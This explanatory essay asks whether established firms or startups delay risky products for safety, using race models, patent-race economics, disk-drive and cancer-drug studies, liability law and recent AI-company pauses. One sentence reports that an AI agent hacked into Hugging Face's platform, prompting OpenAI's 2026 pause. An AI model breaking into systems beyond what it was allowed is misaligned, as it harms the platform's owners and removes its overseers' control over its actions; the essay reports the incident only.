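# Do established firms or startups slow down for safety in technology races?

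## What do "incumbent", "startup" and "slowing for safety" mean?

A technology race is a contest in which firms gain by being first to develop or sell a new technology. Drug makers raced to produce human insulin, carmakers and software firms raced to put driverless cars on the road, and several companies are now racing to build more capable AI models. These products can hurt people, and firms in the same race have handled that danger differently. Some launched as soon as the product worked, while others delayed it or gave it up.

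Whether established firms take more care than startups depends largely on what "established" means and what counts as care. An established company may be more careful because it has customers and a reputation to lose, while a startup has neither. But it may also be less careful, because it has shareholders to please and a market to defend, while a startup's founders can build the firm around caution from the first day.

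### Why speed competes with safety

Coming first brings several advantages. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at the AI company OpenAI, lists patents and trade secrets, customers who are reluctant to switch because of the trouble involved, and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and talent. Safety work reduces these gains because it takes money and takes engineers' time away from the product. A firm has to test the system, study its likely effects and sometimes do new research to learn how to make it reliable.

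The danger is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do and all end up worse off. In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both test their products fully, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 50. If only one firm skips the tests, its chance rises to 70 per cent and its rival's falls to 30. Skipping also costs a firm an expected 15 in lawsuits and lost customers.

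So the firm that skips alone gets 70 − 15 = 55, more than the 50 it would get by testing. If the rival has already skipped, a firm gets 30 by testing and 50 − 15 = 35 by skipping too. Each firm therefore does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and get 35, when they could have had 50 by testing. Their chances of winning are the same as if both had tested, but their products are more dangerous. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

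If the expected bill rises from 15 to 25, the trap disappears, because a firm that skips testing alone now gets 45, compared with 50 if it tests. Askell and colleagues explain safety standards in the drug industry in a similar way. Drug companies also gain from speed, but regulators, courts and customers make a safety failure expensive enough to keep standards up.

The basic mechanism is familiar to economists, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates its size. The mechanism rests on assumptions that can fail. Being first may not pay much, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Where that holds, firms have less reason to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about the contest to build AI with broad, human-like abilities, disputes the payoffs on the grounds that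 racing makes a rival more likely to race and that the prize may be smaller than it looks. A race also doesn't need a finish line. AI companies may be trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely, in which case the pressure lasts as long as the gaps between them stay small.

### Three measures of an incumbent

In ordinary use, an incumbent is an established firm with profits, customers and a reputation that predate the new technology. A startup, or new entrant, is a young firm with little existing business, whose value rests mostly on the new technology. Scholars of innovation define the terms more precisely. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) count a firm as an incumbent if it made or sold the previous generation of the product, whatever its size. Size is a poor substitute for that test. Of the 53 radically new household and office products in their main comparison,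 small and medium-sized incumbents introduced 17 per cent and large newcomers 11 per cent, so sorting by size alone would have misclassified the firms behind more than a quarter of the products.

Chandy, Prabhu and Antia (2003), in *What Will the Future Bring?*, split the idea further. Heavy investment in the old product and a strong position in the old market should both, they argue, make managers cling to what they have, while wealth gives them the means to experiment. Their subject was how hard firms push a new product (they surveyed banks facing the arrival of internet banking), and not how carefully. Still, a similar separation helps with safety, where three things matter:

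1. Profits the new technology threatens. A firm whose old product would lose sales to the new one may not mind a delay, risk or no risk.
2. Position in the race. The leader is the firm ahead and a follower is a firm behind it, whatever their age or size. A month's delay means one thing to a firm with a year's lead and another to a firm that is a week behind.
3. Assets and reputation at stake, meaning what the firm would lose to courts and angry customers if the product did harm.

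These measures often classify the same company differently. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, Google was rich and led web search. It had a comparable language model, LaMDA, but had chosen not to open it to the public, as the magazine Entrepreneur reported. Google was an incumbent by its assets and threatened profits, but a follower in public chatbots.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both began as startups, and by 2026 both were leaders among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. High revenue does not imply spare money, since OpenAI also made an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter. Neither company had an older business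 for AI to destroy, though each new model takes sales from the last one. By Chandy and Tellis's test, both are now incumbents with respect to the next generation of models. Because a firm's status can change, it should be classified by what it was on the day it decided whether to go ahead.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI entered the race as a newcomer, but in February 2026 it became part of an established firm, Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The merger did not change how xAI's models ranked against competitors' models, and chatbots still did not threaten SpaceX's launch business, but a scandal at xAI could now hurt a business four times its size.

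### What counts as slowing

Slowing for safety means accepting a delay in development or release, at a cost, in order to reduce harm. Firms do it in five main ways:

- They withhold a product that they could sell.
- They release it in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers, as University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts.
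- They pause development, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.
- They drop a project altogether because they doubt that they can make it safe.
- They add tests that cost time.

Pacing, a milder option than a pause, means limiting the speed of capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Some safety measures don't count as slowing for safety because they delay nothing. For example, lowering a driverless car's top speed makes the car less useful but need not delay its release.

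A company can slow for safety out of self-interest. If it postpones a launch because it fears lawsuits, it is still trying to prevent the harm that would lead to them. Postponing the launch to protect sales of an older product does not count as slowing for safety, even if the public ends up equally safe.

### Three checks for a safety motive

Products run late for many reasons, and a firm looks better if it attributes a delay to caution than if it admits that the product did not work. Three checks help to distinguish delays for safety from other delays.

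The firm should have given something up by delaying. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies to AI the idea of a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that carries a political, reputational or monetary cost. It distinguishes four kinds. A public promise to test a model ties the firm's hands, and harms the firm only if it breaks the promise. Testing facilities are a sunk cost, incurred from the start. Installment costs, such as continuing inspections, fall due later. Reducible costs come up front but may shrink with time. Lost time in a race is closest to a sunk cost, because later success cannot recover it. A firm loses almost nothing by postponing a product that was not ready anyway. The costs of OpenAI's summer pause included monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, according to the company's own estimate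 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The firm should also have given safety as its reason at the time, because anyone can claim a good motive afterwards. In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" (quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July, a week before the planned launch, he announced a second delay for more safety tests, arguing that nobody can recall a model once it is public (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Only the July delay meets this criterion, and the planned and actual release dates alone would not distinguish it from the June delay.

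Finally, no other cause should explain the delay better. A government order is one such cause, and it is easy to spot. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, though from the outside this looked like a drastic act of caution. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws it had seen minor and the order a misunderstanding. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that same month, reportedly at the government's request.

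A weak product is much harder to detect. Liu quotes online sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. The sceptics had no evidence that this had happened at OpenAI. The company holds the evidence that could settle the question, so this check often shows only that a weak product is a possible explanation.

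| | Google keeps its chatbot from the public, late 2022 | OpenAI delays its open-weight model, July 2025 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits under threat | Large: web search | Some: a free model could replace paid ones | Few beyond sales of its own older models |
| Position in the race | Follower in public chatbots | Leader in chatbots, but no open-weight language model since 2019 | Among the leaders |
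| Assets and reputation at stake | Very large | Large | Large |
| Did the delay cost the firm something? | Yes: a rival took the lead with the public | Yes, though the length was uncertain | Yes: customers lost both models |
| Was safety the reason given at the time? | Partly: wrong answers and the firm's reputation | Yes | No: the firm disputed the danger |
| Does another cause explain it better? | Possibly: protecting search | Possibly: unfinished work, after the June delay | Yes: a government order |
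| Slowing for safety? | Perhaps in part | Probably | No |

It is unclear whether Google slowed for safety, because it had two possible motives for waiting to release a chatbot. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, told staff that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, according to the CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. That concern was self-interested, but it was about a real harm. Google could also have waited because a good chatbot might draw people away from its search page.

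### The restraint that nobody records

All of these checks work only for delays that somebody noticed. When a company shelves a product, there may be no announcement and no victim, and the memo that ended the project stays private. An accident leaves injured people, court files and news reports. Researchers who work from public records therefore see recklessness far more clearly than restraint. This is a selection problem, because the cases they can find differ systematically from the cases they can't.

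For example, the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gathers news reports and sorts them by whether an AI system did harm or might plausibly have done so. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) classifies the July 2025 delay as "Complementary Information", neither an incident nor a hazard. OpenAI's 2026 pause also has an entry, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), but the monitor's explanation there is based on what the AI agent did when it broke into another company's platform. This is appropriate for a register of harm, but it means that a count of the monitor's incidents cannot show who held back.

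Research on innovation has the same gap. Chandy and Tellis credit each product to the firm that first sold it, so they don't count a company that invented something but held it back. They cite scholars who think established firms often hold back inventions for fear of undercutting their own sales, until an outsider launches first.

It is hard to say whether the gap in the record makes incumbents or startups look better. A large company with dozens of projects can drop one without outsiders hearing of it, which would hide incumbents' caution. A startup that gives up its only product may have to close, and its restraint then looks like an ordinary business failure. Firms that trade on a careful image also have a strong reason to announce their pauses, which skews the record further. Even a clean safety record is ambiguous, because a company that never launched a product would also have one.

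Counts of known cases can also mislead. In Chandy and Tellis's main comparison, large firms introduced 42 per cent of the radical products, fewer than small and medium-sized firms did. But firms of that size never made up more than a quarter of one per cent of American manufacturers in the years they checked, so large firms introduced far more radical products per firm. Likewise, a count of five pauses by startups and two by incumbents would mean little without knowing how many startups and incumbents had a risky product and went ahead. The fairest comparisons are between firms that faced the same decision at about the same time.

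## Does an existing business give a firm reason to wait?

A startup that launches a new product gains everything the product earns. An established firm with the same product gains less, because some of the buyers would otherwise have bought its old one. This gives the established firm a reason to wait that is unrelated to safety, but that affects how much profit it gives up by delaying for safety. Once a rival is able to launch first, the existing business can instead give the firm a reason to hurry.

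Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its old product and would earn 150 a year with the new one. If a startup launches the new product first, the startup earns 60 a year and the incumbent earns only 40.

### The replacement effect

Without a rival, the incumbent earns 100 if it doesn't launch and 150 if it does, so launching adds 50 to its profit. The other 100 replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

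The idea comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares two industries. In one, a monopolist invents a cheaper way to make its product. In the other, many firms compete, and an outside inventor licenses the same method to them. If P is the monopolist's profit before the invention and P′ its profit afterwards, the monopolist gains P′ − P. When the cost saving is large, the inventor can collect royalties equal to the whole of P′ and has no earlier profit to lose. In the example's figures, the inventor gains 150 and the monopolist gains 50. When the saving is small, the inventor charges the full saving on every unit sold. The monopolist still gains less, because it sells fewer units to keep its price up.

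The incumbent's handicap shrinks, relative to the prize, as the invention gets better. Arrow proved that the ratio of the outside inventor's gain to the incumbent's falls steadily as the cost saving grows. If the new product earned 1,000 a year instead of 150, an inventor with no old business could gain 1,000 and the incumbent 900. The replacement effect is therefore a strong reason to hold back a modest improvement, but a weak reason to hold back a technology that would earn far more than the old business.

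Arrow's result depends on the assumptions that only the monopolist can invent and that the invention is a cheaper way to make the same product. He said that a monopoly open to newcomers with their own inventions should count as closer to competition. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the incumbent can have a stronger incentive than a startup when the invention is a new product sold alongside the old one. A startup has to compete with the old product, while a firm that owns both can set their prices so that neither undercuts the other. In the example, the incumbent's gain of 50 is close to the startup's 60. If the incumbent could earn 170 from the two products together, it would gain 70 and have more incentive to invent than the startup, even if no rival threatened it.

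### The preemption incentive

If the startup is ready to launch, the incumbent can no longer count on earning 100 by waiting. It will earn 150 if it moves first and 40 if it does not, so moving first now adds 110 to its earnings.

| Firm and situation | Yearly profit if it launches first | Yearly profit if it does not | Gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, no rival | 150 | 100 | 50 |
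| Incumbent, rival ready to launch | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Startup | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The incumbent has the same managers and product in both situations, but it moves slowly in one and quickly in the other. Economists call its extra reason to move early the preemption incentive.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this the basis of a theory of patent races in 1982. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) explains that they assumed invention is deterministic, so that spending on research buys a predictable result. The race then works like an auction. For each year of the patent, the startup would bid up to 60 and the incumbent up to 110, so the incumbent wins and remains a monopolist. The incumbent outbids the startup whenever one firm selling both products would earn more than two competing firms would earn in total. Here, one firm would earn 150, while two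 would earn 60 + 40 = 100. The incumbent can bid 50 more than the startup because winning prevents competition from reducing total profit by that amount.

An incumbent can develop a product quickly and still be slow to release it, because winning the patent does not commit it to selling anything. Once it holds the patent, nobody threatens it, and its gain from a launch drops back to 50. If bringing the product to market cost 55 a year, the incumbent would not launch it, whereas the startup would have launched it for a profit of 5.

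In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), Stephen Salant objected that an incumbent need not race at all if it expects to buy the patent from the winner. He wrote that Gilbert and Newbery had tacitly assumed that nobody can sell a patent. If patents can be sold, the firm that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, a startup with the patent would make 60 a year by using it, and the incumbent would pay up to 110 for it, so both gain from a sale at any price in between.

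The figure of 110 also depends on the incumbent shutting the startup out by moving first, which a strong patent might allow. If the startup can launch its own version a few months later, and the incumbent then earns 70, launching first gains the incumbent only 30 over the 40 it would otherwise have had. That is less than the 50 it would gain with no rival. Preemption is a reason to hurry only if being first keeps a rival out or at least discourages it.

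Models differ in how much a head start discourages rivals. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes one group of models in which an arbitrarily small advantage makes the rival give up, and the leader can then behave like a monopolist again. In another group, past research doesn't affect the current chance of a discovery, so no firm can pull ahead, preemption is impossible, and every firm keeps spending until one succeeds.

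### When nobody knows who will succeed

Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery by dropping the assumption that research is predictable. In her model, a firm's spending affects its chances but doesn't guarantee success, and the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less often. The replacement effect applies again because the incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds. If it spends more on research, it ends those profits sooner, a deterrent the startup doesn't face because it has no existing profits to lose.

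A rough calculation shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the startup will succeed this year with probability *q* if the incumbent does not. The incumbent can expect 150 if it succeeds and 100 − 60*q* if it doesn't, so success is worth 50 + 60*q* to it. That is 50 when *q* is zero, as for the unthreatened firm, and 110 when *q* is one, as for the firm about to lose its market. When *q* is above one sixth, success is worth more to the incumbent than the 60 it is worth to the startup.

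More drastic products favour the startup. If the new product completely replaced the old one, so that the winner earned 150 and the loser nothing, success would be worth 50 + 100*q* to the incumbent and 150 to the startup. The startup would have more to gain unless its own success were certain (*q* = 1).

The incumbent's decision therefore depends heavily on how likely its managers think a rival is to arrive soon, and they may know little about that. Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* models an incumbent that cannot see its challenger's costs, while the challenger knows everything about the incumbent. Even a small probability of losing the patent then leads the incumbent to invest inefficiently early, at the point where it would be no worse off if the challenger won. A small *q* adds only a little to the incumbent's hurry in the calculation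 above, but in this model, where the incumbent also chooses when to invest, the same small risk can eliminate all the benefit of waiting.

Some reasons to wait don't depend on having an existing product. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe a contest between two firms in which one enters early with a low-quality product, while the other keeps developing, sells a better one and makes more money. The firm that enters early may well be the incumbent.

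### What kept disk-drive makers waiting

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines how strong these incentives are in practice, using data on makers of computer hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. In that period, firms that sold 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers had to decide whether and when to make 3.5-inch ones. The industry had changed drive sizes before. According to an earlier draft of the paper (Igami, 2013), only about half of incumbents ever moved to the next size over the industry's successive generations, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

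Nobody can observe the same firm with and without an old business, so Igami built a model of the industry and removed the incentives one at a time. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. He then worked out production costs, and the profit a firm could expect with any number of competitors, from this estimate. Finally, he looked for the one-off costs of adopting the new technology that best explained which firms switched, entered, stayed put or quit each year.

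To remove the fear of losing old sales, he split every incumbent in the simulation into two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. To remove preemption, he had firms assume they could not influence the spread of the new drives.

Igami measured the delay as the share of newcomers that had adopted the new size minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period. In the 2013 draft, this gap was 10.3 percentage points. It fell to 5.3 points when incumbents had no old sales to protect and rose to 16.5 when they had no reason to preempt, so the two incentives affected the same firms in opposite directions and with similar strength. In the published version, protecting old sales explains at least 57 per cent of the gap.

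Igami's cost estimates count against the usual explanation for such delays, sluggish management. Incumbents could adopt the new drives more cheaply than newcomers. When he assumed the same cost for both groups, the gap widened to almost 52 points. This doesn't prove that incumbents were better engineers, because a newcomer's cost included the price of entering the industry, most of which it could recover by selling the business.

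The threat of competition also affected when incumbents switched. An incumbent's estimated chance of switching in a given year rose to 37 per cent in the run-up to 1988, when demand was about to take off, and then fell to 1 per cent. By that time about a dozen firms were making the new drives and there was little profit left for one more, so an incumbent that had not yet switched did better to give up.

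These results come from one industry and rely on strong assumptions, such as that firms correctly foresaw demand years ahead. However, Igami and Nathan Yang found the same trade-off among hamburger chains in Canada, where a new restaurant can take customers from the chain's existing restaurants but also keep a competitor out of the neighbourhood. The delays did not make anyone safer in either industry.

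### The portfolio effect

A firm's existing sales affect when it wants to launch, but whether it can abandon a product altogether depends more on what else it is working on (the portfolio effect). Arrow noticed that a large corporation running many small research projects "acts as its own insurance company", because the successes pay for the failures. A firm with a single project has no such insurance and may not survive dropping it.

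Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested this question on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began trying on patients between 1990 and 2002. American regulators require three rounds of trials. Phase I usually involves fewer than 30 people and mainly tests whether a drug is safe. Phase II, with up to a few hundred patients, also tests whether it works, and Phase III can involve thousands. At the time, the three phases cost an average of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million, so each step forward was a significant decision. Guedj and Scharfstein classed companies with yearly revenue below $30 million as early-stage and the rest as mature.

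Suppose a Phase II trial costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*, success is worth *X*, and the firm could instead abandon the drug and sell it for *A*. Shareholders want the trial to go ahead if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. The managers of a one-drug firm would lose their jobs or the use of their specialised knowledge if the drug were abandoned, so they also count a private benefit, *b*, and go ahead if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*. If the trial costs 24 and has a 10 per cent chance of earning 200, and the drug has no resale value, shareholders expect to lose 4 and would stop, but managers whose private benefit is 10 would go ahead. The executives who choose between drugs in a large company have no such stake in any one drug.

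The trial results fit this reasoning. Early-stage firms took 61.4 per cent of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3 per cent for mature firms. The early-stage firms' drugs then did worse. Tumours shrank in about 6 per cent of their Phase II patients, compared with 12 per cent for mature firms, and 13.6 per cent of the drugs went on to Phase III within three years, compared with 34.9 per cent. By the end of the study, mature firms had dropped, or apparently dropped, 43 per cent of the drugs they had started with, while early-stage firms had dropped 25 per cent.

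Money made a large difference among the early-stage firms, as Guedj and Scharfstein found when they separated those with less than $30 million in cash from the rest:

| | Mature firms | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Share of those moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

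The last figure is a single drug out of 31. Early-stage firms with little cash behaved much like mature ones, so youth alone does not explain the pattern. The firms that kept developing poor drugs had few alternatives and enough money to continue. In these trials, spare cash seems to have removed the main thing that would have stopped them, though one might expect it to help a startup afford a pause.

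There are other possible explanations. Startups might gamble on bolder drugs with larger rewards, but accounting for novelty and market size barely changed the results, and the few drugs that early-stage firms brought to market sold less than those of mature firms. Large companies might run trials better because they have run more of them, an explanation that Guedj and Scharfstein doubt but do not rule out. Managers of small firms may also be sincerely too optimistic, which would look the same in the data as trying to keep their jobs. Finally, companies choose drugs for their commercial as well as medical prospects. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a comparison of more than 3,000 projects at established drug makers and biotech companies, treats this selection as the main difficulty in judging which kind of firm performs better.

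The study is good evidence that firms with several projects find it easier to stop one, but much weaker evidence that they are more careful about harm. The share of patients who had a toxic reaction in Phase I did not significantly predict whether a drug moved forward, and most of the evidence that early-stage firms chose badly concerns drugs that failed to shrink tumours. Dropping such a drug spares some patients a treatment with side effects and little hope of success, but it also saves the company money, so concern for patients need not be why the company stopped.

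Companies also stop because they run out of money, which should not be counted as restraint. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* gives the example of Marshall Edwards, which abandoned its cancer drug phenoxodiol in 2009 because it could not raise enough money to continue.

Regulators also limited the damage in these trials. A startup could push a poor drug into Phase II, but it could not sell the drug without showing that it worked. In a race without that requirement, a one-product firm that is unwilling to stop would release its product to customers.

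### Delay that protects profits and delay that protects people

An incumbent that delays a new product only because the product is dangerous is slowing down for safety, but one that would delay even a harmless product is protecting its existing profits. Delaying to protect profits can make people less safe if the new product is safer than the one customers have to keep using.

A firm that would gain little from launching a product gives up little by delaying it for safety tests. Suppose the product might injure people, and a year of testing would save any seller the same expected 55 in compensation and lost customers, so that firms differ only in what they give up by waiting. An incumbent with no rival would give up 50, so it tests. A startup would give up 60, so it launches. If the startup is about to launch, the incumbent would give up 110 by waiting, so it launches too.

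The unthreatened incumbent in this case is slowing for safety, since it would have launched a harmless product immediately and gained 50. Its old business only reduces the profit it gives up by waiting. If bringing the product to market also cost 55 a year, the firm would have waited even if the product were harmless, and outsiders could not infer from the delay how much it cared about safety. Any tests it ran while waiting could still be useful.

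The portfolio effect similarly makes caution easier. A company with twenty products can abandon a dangerous one and lose a twentieth of its prospects, whereas a startup that abandons its only product may fail. This incentive remains even when a rival is coming, so it may last longer than the caution of an unthreatened monopolist. But it depends on the product being a small part of the business, so a large firm that has staked most of its future on one technology is in much the same position as the startup.

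Google's decision to keep its chatbot from the public is hard to interpret for this reason. While no competitor had a popular chatbot, waiting protected Google's search business and Google gave up little by it, so even a mild worry about wrong answers could have decided the matter. After ChatGPT was released, Google stood to lose much more by waiting. An incumbent's behaviour after a rival appears is therefore better evidence of its motives than its behaviour before. In the example, a firm that keeps testing after a rival appears gives up 110, compared with 50 before.

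## Does having more to lose make a firm more careful?

An existing business changes what a firm gives up by waiting, and wealth changes how much it can lose if it causes an accident. A rich firm can lose a great deal in court, while a startup can lose only what it owns before it goes bankrupt. Established firms should therefore take more care, and studies of oil drilling and industrial pollution broadly support this. But those studies mostly compare firms by how much they could pay rather than by how long they have existed, and some wealthy firms have found ways to protect their money from lawsuits.

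### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a product has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and $5 million of safety work would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The work is worth doing because it prevents an expected $10 million of harm. A firm that could pay the full $1 billion saves $10 million in expected liability, so it does the work. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million. The work saves it 1 per cent of that, or $0.5 million, so it does not spend the $5 million.

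A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court might order it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such firms behave under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any accident it causes. In the model, firms with very few assets take no care, and above a certain point care rises with assets. In the example, the safety work pays for itself once a firm has $500 million, even though that would cover only half the harm.

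Limited assets also make a firm too willing to launch. The firm with $50 million expects to lose 2 per cent of that, or $1 million, so it will launch any product that would earn more than $1 million. The rich firm would spend $5 million on safety and still expect to pay $10 million in damages, so it will launch only if the product would earn more than $15 million. If the product would earn $8 million, the poor firm launches it without the safety work and the rich firm doesn't launch it. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

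Many courts instead apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. This makes precautions more attractive, because a careful firm escapes liability. If the court regards the $5 million of safety work as proper care, the work removes the whole 2 per cent risk of a ruinous judgment and pays for itself once the firm has $250 million in assets.

| Firm's assets | Saving from safety work under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the firm spend $5 million? |
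|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No, under either rule |
| $300 million | $3 million | $6 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes, under both rules |

The negligence rule does less to stop bad launches. A careful firm doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it launches any product worth more than the $5 million it spends on care.

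Wealthier firms are not always more careful. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, point out that when the size of the harm is uncertain, theory no longer predicts whether large firms will be safer than small ones. One complication is that a firm facing bankruptcy may pay for safety with money that its victims would otherwise have collected, which makes safety cheaper for the firm. In the example, this effect reduces the poor firm's true cost of the safety work from $5 million to $4.95 million, far too little to change its decision.

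### Reputation as something to lose

After an accident, a firm can lose its customers' trust as well as any assets a court takes. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that the prospect of repeat business is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality only if the profits it would lose on future sales are worth more than what it would gain by cheating.

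For example, suppose a firm earns $10 million a year more than it could by closing down and using its resources elsewhere. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those future profits are worth $100 million today. The firm would not risk losing them to save $60 million on quality, but a firm with no such profits would take the saving. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must generally pay more than the lowest competitive price, since a seller without the extra profit has nothing to lose. By the same reasoning, heavy advertising can be a sign of reliability, because the firm cannot get the money back if customers leave.

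An incumbent usually has more trust to lose, as Google's Jeff Dean argued when he compared Google with a small startup. But the condition concerns future profits, and investors may expect a startup to earn a lot. If the firm with $50 million in assets also had prospects worth $600 million that an accident would destroy, the safety work would save it $6.5 million, so it would spend the $5 million. In a technology race, however, those prospects may depend on arriving first, and then the high valuation also makes delay more expensive.

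Concern for its reputation makes a firm more careful only if customers learn about the harm it causes and care about it. An oil company rarely sells to the people whose well water it pollutes, and buyers of crude oil have little reason to ask how carefully the company drilled for it. Oil drilling is therefore a good industry for studying the effect of liability separately from that of reputation.

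### What happened when Texas made oil producers post bonds

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law, passed in June 2001, that made it harder for oil and gas producers to leave their clean-up costs to the public. From March 2002, each producer renewing its annual licence had to show that someone would cover clean-up costs beyond its own assets. Producers usually did this by buying a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or similar company. Insurers based the price partly on a producer's finances and safety history, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

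The law hit small producers hardest. Boomhower sorted firms into fifths by size and estimated what share of each group left the industry each year:

| Firm size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

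These were very small businesses. A firm with revenue of about $1 million a year was in the top fifth, and most firms in the bottom fifth took in less than $27,000. They weren't startups, though. The figures cover only firms already producing before 1997, so even the smallest had been in business for about five years. The rule seems to have driven out firms that could not cheaply guarantee their clean-up costs.

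Safety improved mainly among the small producers. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about a third among the smallest 80 per cent of firms, when Boomhower weighted each firm by the number of sites it ran. The largest fifth showed no clear change. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. An unplugged well can leak methane into the air and contaminate groundwater, and if its owner has disappeared, the state must pay to seal it.

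Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. A national change in drilling might have caused part of this, so Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule. The estimated fall was then 51 per cent. Boomhower could not reliably match blowout records to firms, so this result doesn't show whether small producers were responsible for the improvement.

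Part of the improvement came from many of the producers with the worst records leaving, with most of their output going to larger firms with better records. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, nearly 13 per cent of the most productive sites changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with about 4 per cent in the years around it. Bonding can therefore make an industry safer even if no individual manager becomes more careful. However, the small producers' records improved when their finances came under scrutiny and the large producers' records did not, which matters for the comparison between kinds of firm.

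### How large firms avoid having something to lose

A wealthy company can reduce its liability by letting a poor one do the dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought back the Kepone. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid, according to Alberini and Austin.

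Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked across the American economy for signs that large companies avoid liability by moving dangerous work into separate small firms. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which may cause disease decades after exposure, leaving time for the small firm to close before anyone falls ill. Using data on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when courts made it easier to hold companies liable, they linked the legal changes to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. But their evidence is indirect, because they did not trace each small firm back to a large company trying to escape a lawsuit.

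Later work on pollution found a somewhat different pattern. Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability in the first place, which made the law look useless or even harmful. After allowing for this, they concluded that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe, but that smaller firms were associated with more spills in states that had it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier work, though *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that their number had not necessarily grown. Large companies may have been giving dangerous work to existing small firms instead of setting up new ones.

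If large companies hire small contractors because the contractors have little to lose, safety records make small firms look worse and large firms look better than they deserve. Accidents go on the contractor's record, not the large company's.

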